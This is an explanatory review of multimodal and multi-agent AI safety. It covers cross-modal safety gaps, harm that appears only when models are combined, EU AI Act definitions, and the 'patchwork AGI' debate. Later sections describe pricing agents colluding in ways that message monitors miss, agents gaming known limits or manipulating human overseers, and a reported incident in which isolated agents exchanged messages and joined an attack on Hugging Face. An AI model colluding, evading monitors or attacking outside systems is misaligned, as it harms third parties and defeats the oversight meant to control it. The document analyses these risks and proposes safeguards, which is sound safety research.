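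Peng and colleagues describe this as a possible downside of combining interpretation and generation. Their other main example is weaker. Janus-Pro was safe 63.5% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the chat version of DeepSeek-VL, which only interprets images. But Janus-Pro's builders started from a language model without safety training, and the version of DeepSeek-VL that also lacks such training scored 64.8%. The missing safety training could therefore explain nearly all of the gap. To show that learning to generate images made BAGEL less safe, someone would have to give the same language model similar further training without image generation.

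Many open unified models have no practical way to refuse a request for an image. Seven of those Peng and colleagues tested never refused a request for an unsafe image. They attribute this to the separate generation process, which they say makes refusal structurally difficult.

Leading commercial models can refuse such requests, but they too appear less safe when they produce images than when they produce text. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested unified models on four tasks that produce images and three that produce text. GPT-5's output was harmful in 26.4% to 34.8% of cases on the image tasks and 5.5% to 12.7% on the text tasks. For Gemini 2.5, the ranges were 43.5% to 53.9% and 26.5% to 36.4%. However, the image tasks targeted a set of 781 harmful results and the text tasks a different set of 1,226, so the image set may have been harder to recognize as harmful.

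The four image tasks share the same targets, so their results are easier to compare. GPT-5 produced a harmful picture 26.4% of the time from a written request and 34.8% of the time when it had to combine several pictures. Some open models showed the opposite pattern, such as OmniGen2, whose rate fell from 55.8% to 26.1%, perhaps because it often failed to combine the pictures. Unlike Pan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues did not exclude cases that a model failed to understand.

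Results also depend heavily on how openly harmful the requests are. Show-o2 responded safely to 89.4% of Peng and colleagues' text requests but gave harmful answers to 54.1% of Lee and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues placed their requests in ordinary contexts so that simple filters wouldn't catch them.

### Safety training that doesn't carry over

One likely cause of these failures is that developers do most safety training in text. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving MiniCPM-o 2.6 further safety training with different datasets. The table shows how often it then responded harmfully:

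| Safety training | Text | Picture and text | Picture, speech and text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 15.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% |
| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| Pictures and text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 25.2% |

Training with pictures helped just as much on text tests and far more on picture tests. It also helped on speech tests, though less. The two datasets differ in content and training method, so modality may not explain the whole difference. Converting the training data into the same form as the test helped a little more, but the improvement was still smallest for the three-modality form. Developers therefore can't expect to solve the problem just by converting old training examples into speech and pictures.

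Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, offer a more detailed explanation based on changes in a model's hidden states. They took the average hidden state for harmful text requests that a model refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. A request's position along the resulting direction, r, indicates how strongly the model tends to refuse it. Putting the same request into a picture or a recording moves its hidden state in another direction, g. The further it moves, the less well r separates the requests that the model refuses from those it answers.

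To test whether this shift causes the failures, Guo and colleagues subtracted part of it from the hidden state h:

h′ = h − λg,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. They first removed any part of g that pointed along r, so the correction doesn't directly push the model toward refusing. Even so, later layers moved harmful requests toward refusal, which suggests that the model's safety training was still there but the shift had kept it from working. Too strong a correction made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

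An improved version adjusts the correction to each request. On requests from *Omni-SafetyBench*, it lowered the rate of harmful responses from 54.5% to 27.5% for Qwen3-Omni, and from 65.7% to 20.8% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Omni. It worked less well on another test, which combines pictures with text, where MiniCPM-o 4.5's rate fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%. Guo and colleagues' starting rate for Qwen3-Omni is far higher than Pan and colleagues' rates for the same model, so the two teams' figures aren't comparable.

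*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) gives a related account, in which the signal to refuse weakens in a model's middle layers when modalities interact. Both accounts concern requests that the model would refuse in text. They do little to explain cases in which every part of the input is harmless.

### Harm that only the combination reveals

Peng and colleagues give the example of an instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire, paired with a photograph of high-voltage equipment. Each is harmless by itself, so a separate filter for each modality would approve both. A model has to relate the two to recognize the danger.

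*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,196 scenarios, each with an image, a sound and a remark in text. The safe and unsafe versions of a scenario differ in only one or two details. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 64.5% and 64.4%.

The models made opposite mistakes. In scenarios about social harm, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recognized 82.6% of the safe cases but only 22.6% of the unsafe ones. In scenarios about property damage, OmniVinci recognized 92.6% of the unsafe cases but only 16.6% of the safe ones, so it evidently treated almost everything as dangerous. Replacing the images with written descriptions made the models more accurate, which suggests that they had trouble finding the relevant detail in the images. But Luong and colleagues had generated the images from these same descriptions, so the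 descriptions probably made that detail unusually prominent.

The same difficulty arises with several images. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, collected sets of pictures that are harmless one by one but harmful together, and mixed them with harmless sets:

| System | Harmful sets detected | Harmless sets approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% | 96.5% |
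| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Lv and colleagues merged each set into one picture for the moderation service, which accepts only single images. Merging may have lowered the service's score, since GPT-5.4's detection rate fell to 58.5% when it received merged pictures. MiShield-8B, their own model, had an advantage because they trained it on similar sets.

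Half of the sets in the test were harmful, a far larger share than a real service would receive. If only 1 in 100 sets were harmful, Claude Opus 4.6 would correctly flag 94 out of 10,000 sets and wrongly flag about 3,240, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. About 9% of MiShield-8B's flags would be correct.

### Combinations of separately safe models

People can also combine models that different companies have tested separately. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that testing each model for misuse is inadequate because a combination can enable harm even if its most capable model never produces anything harmful and nobody bypasses that model's safeguards. In the paper's clearest result, two models together succeeded at a set of harmful tasks 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

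This is good evidence that the problem exists, but the figure is a poor measure of today's risk. The models date from 2024 or earlier, a language model generated the tasks, and another language model, rather than human experts, judged the results. Some of the weaker models could already do a fair share of the tasks alone, and combining them with a stronger model added less. The result also concerns what a determined person could do with models from several sources, rather than how often people do it.

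### What three kinds of safeguard can catch

One reply is to test the whole system, which can reveal failures that come from the links between its parts. For example, no test of GPT-4o's text could have revealed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. The same applies to the software that connects agents. *AgentRFC* (2026) warns that security properties of individual protocols can fail when a program passes results from one protocol to another, for instance when text with hidden instructions reaches an agent that assigns tasks.

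A safety test of a linked system covers only that combination of models, so replacing one model means testing again. Nobody can test every combination that users might make. A hundred models can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, not counting the different orders in which they can run or the forms their inputs can take.

Providers can also monitor use across requests instead of judging each one separately. If one company ran both websites in the phone number example, its records would show the same visitor looking up both halves, but if two companies ran them, each would have a record of only one harmless visit. *Pandora's Toolbox* makes the same point about agents. A monitor that reads every agent's context would help, but the agents may belong to different parties. Companies could share their records, though that would create a serious privacy problem. When people run an open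 model on their own computers, no provider has a record.

A third approach is to judge the added risk of a release, often called its marginal risk, given what is already available. Jones and colleagues credit this idea to Bommasani and colleagues (2023) and Kapoor and colleagues (2024). If M is the set of available models and R(M) is the risk from everything people can do with them, the added risk of a new model m is

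R(M and m) − R(M).

The 43% and 3% in Jones and colleagues' result can serve as a rough measure of risk. If one of the two models is already public, releasing the other adds about 40 percentage points to the risk. A test of the new model alone would suggest a risk of at most 3%. The method therefore captures the danger of combinations that the developer thinks to test.

Measuring added risk has other weaknesses. The result depends on the order of release, so nearly all the added risk would be attributed to whichever of the two models came second. Twenty releases that each add 2 points might all seem acceptable, yet together they would add 40. The developer also can't know which models will appear later. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to test a model for as long as people use it, because any new release could create new risks. This is practical for a company that can still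 change or withdraw its model, but not for one that has published the weights.

### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. It becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-5.5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that uses it.

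The Act doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission offers a more practical criterion. It considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

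The Commission originally proposed a threshold of 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts. The change matters for some smaller any-to-any models. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token, the largest Transfusion model took about 9 × 10²² operations to train, well above the draft threshold but just below the final one. Emu3.5, at about 2.7 × 10²⁴, is far above both.

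The criterion depends on a model's outputs, not its inputs. A model that takes text, images, audio and video but returns only text qualifies just as a text-only model does. ImageBind, which handles six modalities but returns only embeddings, would not qualify however much computation its training took. A model that generates only music seems not to qualify either, because music isn't language. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists "text, audio, image, or video outputs", which is broader than the Commission's own wording.

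The threshold also appears to apply to each model separately rather than to the total for a linked system. A company could therefore link a speech model and an image model that both fall below it, and offer much of what an any-to-any model can do without using any model that the Act defines as general-purpose. The Act's rules for systems would still apply to the product.

Responsibility is divided in the same way. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can fall into a stricter class, whose providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks. That assessment could include misuse of the model in combination with other companies' models, though the provider can only test combinations it knows about.

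A company that puts a system on the market under its own name is the provider of that system, even if every model in it comes from someone else. If the bicycle shop buys a booking agent that contains three companies' models, the company that sells the agent is responsible for how the models work together. For a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as software for hiring staff, the provider must also have written agreements with the suppliers of the system's parts to get the information and technical access it needs to follow the rules.

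Legal responsibility is less clear when the cyclist's assistant contacts the shop's booking agent, which comes from a different company. Each company is responsible for its own system, but neither has put the combination on the market, so the combination has no obvious provider. There is also no obvious provider when a private user combines several public models at home, although other laws still apply to what the user does with them.

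## The proposal that general AI could arise from linked systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. It could arise from many linked systems, none of them general by itself, although discussions of AGI often assume a single model or agent.

### General intelligence as a set of services

Two years before he proposed a vector language for AI systems, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing set of services. Each performs a kind of task, such as translating text or designing a spacecraft. The end point is what he calls comprehensive AI services, and the argument for it has five steps:

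1. AI will gradually become able to automate and speed up every task that people do.
2. Developing AI consists of tasks that people do.
3. AI will therefore become able to automate its own development, including the development of new services.
4. A set of services that can produce any new service on request amounts to general intelligence.
5. No single agent has to contain all these abilities.

The argument depends mostly on the empirical forecast that AI will automate every human task. Anyone who accepts that forecast has already accepted that AI will become general in some form. Whether services can match a single agent at a competitive cost is also an empirical question. Few people would dispute that AI development consists of human tasks, and step 4 is a definition. The model is also partly a recommendation. Drexler calls it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive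 AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a talk.

Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. Each task and each service has an embedding, and the system sends a task to the service whose embedding is most similar. If the cyclist's question about the clicking pedals has a similarity of 0.9 to a service that diagnoses engine noise, the system might try that service. If the cyclist asks for a custom sprocket and no service scores above 0.3, the request falls into a gap between tiles and goes to a slower service that develops new ones. Finding a match takes little computation, since by 2017 an algorithm could find the 100 nearest neighbors among more than 10 million embeddings in milliseconds. But a similar embedding doesn't guarantee that the service can do the task well.

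Drexler considers this arrangement safer partly because it separates developing a system from using it. Translation may require a lot of knowledge about history and chemistry, but a translation service only turns one text into another, and its developers can test it before release. In the usual picture of AGI, one agent improves its own abilities while it pursues goals in the world, so developers never have a finished product to test.

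He also argues that a group of agents need not pursue a consistent goal, even if every member does. For example, three agents voting on three plans might rank them A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking describes the group's choices. This makes the group unlike a single-minded agent, but it doesn't make the group safe, since a financial market also has no single goal and can still crash.

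### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, build on Drexler's idea. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. Their argument can be put this way:

1. No single agent has all the skills that general intelligence requires.
2. Agents differ in their training, tools and control software, so one can often do what another can't.
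3. Agents can find each other, divide up a task and combine the results.
4. For most tasks, a cheap specialist is better value than the most capable general model, so businesses will deploy and link many specialists.
5. A network that can routinely do the full range of human tasks is generally intelligent, even if none of its members is.

All the premises except the last are empirical. The claim that single agents lack important skills is becoming outdated fastest. The paper supports it partly with the finding that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The paper also cites models' trivial mistakes on easy tasks, and success on longer tasks doesn't show that those mistakes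 have stopped. Still, if one model acquires the full range of skills before any network does, the hypothesis is wrong about which comes first.

Drexler mostly describes services that people develop on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. The network might also include people. If agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

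Testing individual models would not reveal a general AI that arose from linking them. The paper suggests tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new combinations produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into a stable, closely connected core. It also says there may be no clear moment when general AI arrives, in which case the trend would matter more than any threshold.

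### Filling gaps with other agents

Combining agents can extend what they can do a great deal, at least on paper. Suppose a task needs five skills, and each agent has each skill with a probability of 70%, independently. A single agent has all five with a probability of 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. In a group of four, at least one agent has any given skill with a probability of 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99.2%, so the group covers all five with a probability of

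0.992⁵ ≈ 96%.

The agents then have to pass their work to one another. If each of four handovers has a 10% chance of losing something essential, the chance of success falls from 96% to about 63% (0.96 × 0.9⁴).

Independence matters even more. If all four agents lack the same skills, the group covers the task only 17% of the time, the same as one agent. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that AI agents can be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies also share the model's gaps, and they can complement each other only through different tools, instructions or information. Using copies therefore supports the premise that agents cooperate easily but weakens the premise that they have complementary skills.

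The gain from linking models is clearest when the missing skill is easy to separate from the rest of the task. HuggingGPT, for example, could give a text-only model speech and image recognition. Using teams of agents has brought large gains on financial analysis that divides into parts, but large losses on crafting tasks whose steps depend on each other. Better routing also can't supply a skill that no agent in the network has. Drexler proposes a service that would develop the missing skill, which depends on how far AI development can be automated.

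### What delegation costs

If quality is equal, handing a task to a specialist pays only when

c_s + t < c_g,

where c_s is the specialist's price, c_g is the general model's price, and t is the cost of finding the specialist, explaining the task and checking the result. Suppose the general model charges $1.00, the specialist $0.20, and t is $0.30. Delegating saves $0.50. If both models become ten times cheaper and t stays the same, delegating costs $0.32 and the general model only $0.10. So t has to fall along with the price of AI, or the network will lose business to general models.

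Tomašev and colleagues expect common protocols such as MCP and A2A to lower these costs, and suggest that such standards may matter as much as better agents. They also expect delays, since businesses had to reorganize before they benefited from electricity and computers, and measured productivity can fall at first. But they warn that if connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

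Protocols mainly make systems easier to connect. They do much less to reduce the work of explaining a task and checking the answer, which may be the larger part. In tests by Kim and colleagues, teams with an orchestrator used about three times as many tokens as single agents. So far, the evidence that systems are becoming easier to connect is stronger than the evidence that they are becoming easier to coordinate.

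### When one component improves

Drexler argues that training a service for one purpose also trains it for similar tasks elsewhere, so one improvement can benefit every system that uses the service. How much each system gains depends on its other parts. In a chain of five independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time, improving one step to 99% raises the chain's success rate only from 59% to 65%. A slightly better component used by a thousand systems may be valuable in total without making any of them much more capable.

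Upgrading a component doesn't always improve the whole system automatically, since a trained connector like BLIP-2's needs retraining when the language model changes. Upgrades can also spread faults, since a new version with a hidden weakness affects every system that adopts it.

### Would a single agent win?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that autonomous agents will displace AI "tools", which only give advice for people to act on. One reason is speed. If AI makes a share f of a process k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

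1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

When a person takes up half the time (f = 0.5), even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Competitors who remove the person can go much faster. The other reason is that agents may be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up, which helps it answer questions as well as act. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

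These arguments are stronger against keeping people in the process than against linking AI systems. Drexler's services can take action, and some of them are agents with bounded tasks. The argument that an agent can do anything a tool can do also applies in reverse, because a set of services can include any agent. Neither version shows which design would be cheaper or more capable in practice.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, addresses Drexler's model directly. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the forecast that services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he expects unified agents to overtake them eventually, for several reasons:

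- Some tasks don't divide well. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote, and he doesn't see how separate services would share that work.
- Services that need the same basic abilities may be more efficient as one system, especially if that system can also learn new tasks quickly.
- Networks that learn their own internal divisions tend to do better than systems whose parts and connections people have designed.
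- A service that coordinates all the others would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wants to avoid.

Ngo expects that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, and says the real disagreement is about how competitive that approach would be. As evidence for specialization, Drexler cites a translation network with several thousand small experts, which came to specialize in different aspects of language during training. This shows that dividing labor is useful, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the network's parts learned their roles together, as Ngo would expect, and people did not define them as separate services.

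Drexler and Ngo also disagree about whether people will stay in charge. Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options to a human leader. Ngo replies that once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's advice, a company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

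Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. Drexler wrote that it would be surprising if one network design were best at playing Go, identifying faces and translating French. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about pictures, which weakens the case for a separate system for each service. Yet developers still link these models to tools and to each other. In the image-editing comparison by Wu and colleagues, a single network beat a pipeline by only about 2 points, though this is weak evidence about the far more capable systems Ngo has in mind.

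It is also uncertain which design would be safer. In a later post, *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) wrote that it is much less clear which kind of AGI to prefer if both receive the same kind of training. One possible advantage of a collective is that people could deploy it under tighter constraints.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways that groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

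Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal get in each other's way or waste effort. The duplicated searches in Anthropic's early research system are a documented, harmless example. Miscoordination could have worse consequences on the road, and one of Hammond and colleagues' case studies concerns driving.

Conflict arises when agents serve different interests, even if none is hostile. A textbook traffic problem called Braess's paradox shows how. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes N/100 minutes, where N is the number of cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Adding a very short link between the routes lets drivers take both narrow roads. Navigation agents that each pick the fastest trip for their own user will all choose this path. Each trip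 then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching alone, because using a wide road would make the trip 85 minutes. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing this problem, particularly in Los Angeles. Accusations are weaker evidence than measurements, so conflict between deployed AI agents is less well documented here than the other two failures.

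Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues (2020), which found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. A simple calculation shows why this can be stable. Suppose two bicycle shops each earn $50 a week at a high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns $90 for one week, and then both earn $10 a week in the price war that follows. If a shop's pricing agent values next week's profit at a fraction δ of this week's, keeping the price high pays when

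50/(1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Each agent only needs to observe the other's prices, so a monitor that reads messages between agents would find nothing.

Drexler is more optimistic about preventing collusion, at least among systems that answer questions. He argues that collusion is easiest when agents are few, similar, and able to observe each other's actions over many rounds. Developers can instead use many different systems, give each only the information it needs, and clear its memory between tasks. A single honest critic could then expose a deceptive answer. But large numbers alone offer little protection. Greenblatt, who investigated a July 2026 incident with two METR researchers, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged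 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Unlike a deceptive answer, a harmful action may succeed without every agent's cooperation.

### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade services in a controlled market with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Market design | Limited access to the outside world, verified identities, deposits, automatic halts |
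| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, repeated test attacks |
| Regulation | Liability rules, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

Four layers that each missed 10% of dangerous events would together miss 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴) if their failures were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same events. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their approach depends on the layers having largely unrelated weaknesses. That could be hard to achieve if several layers use AI monitors built on the same model.

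Some of the market rules work through prices. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. If cheating brings a gain G, and the overseer detects it with probability p, the deposit S deters cheating when

pS > G.

For a gain of $100 and a detection rate of 20%, the deposit must exceed $500. Poor detection therefore requires large deposits, which small, honest companies may not be able to afford.

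Other rules would charge agents for harm to the rest of the market. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. A small tax on each interaction could discourage floods of requests. Further rules could slow or stop the market when transactions suddenly surge. Since capable agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, the paper recommends keeping some limits secret.

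Some of the proposed measures already exist. A2A has signed agent cards, though the proposal would also tie every agent to a legally identified owner. The paper also cites CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that controls where data can go even if an attacker's instructions reach the model. Transaction taxes and automatic trading halts come from financial regulation. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development and recommend building prototypes for narrow, controllable uses first.

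### Doubts about the safeguards

The paper itself raises several of the most serious doubts. A fully isolated market would be safer, but agents are valuable because they can affect the world, and every connection to the world is a possible way out. Having people approve important actions helps only while the number of requests is manageable. If 10,000 agents each made one request an hour and each check took a minute, the market would need about 167 people checking constantly. A capable network might also overwhelm or manipulate the people checking. Gwern's essay adds that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to correct them.

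Competition could undermine the rules too. Safety checks take time and computation, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but this would work only if buyers valued the certificates. Certifying each agent also can't show that a combination of them is safe. International rules would be needed to stop developers from moving to a less strict market, but Ngo considers it unwise to rely on global coordination to prevent people from building dangerous agents.

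Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to interpret one system's internal reasoning. This advantage depends on overseers being able to understand the transactions, so it would shrink if agents exchanged caches instead of text. The pricing example also shows that harmful coordination can occur even when every transaction looks normal.

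Governing the market also requires some central power. The body that registers agents, freezes their deposits and halts trading could become a target for capture by powerful people or by the network it is supposed to control. Spreading that power among several bodies would make capture harder, but it could slow the response when agents act much faster than people.
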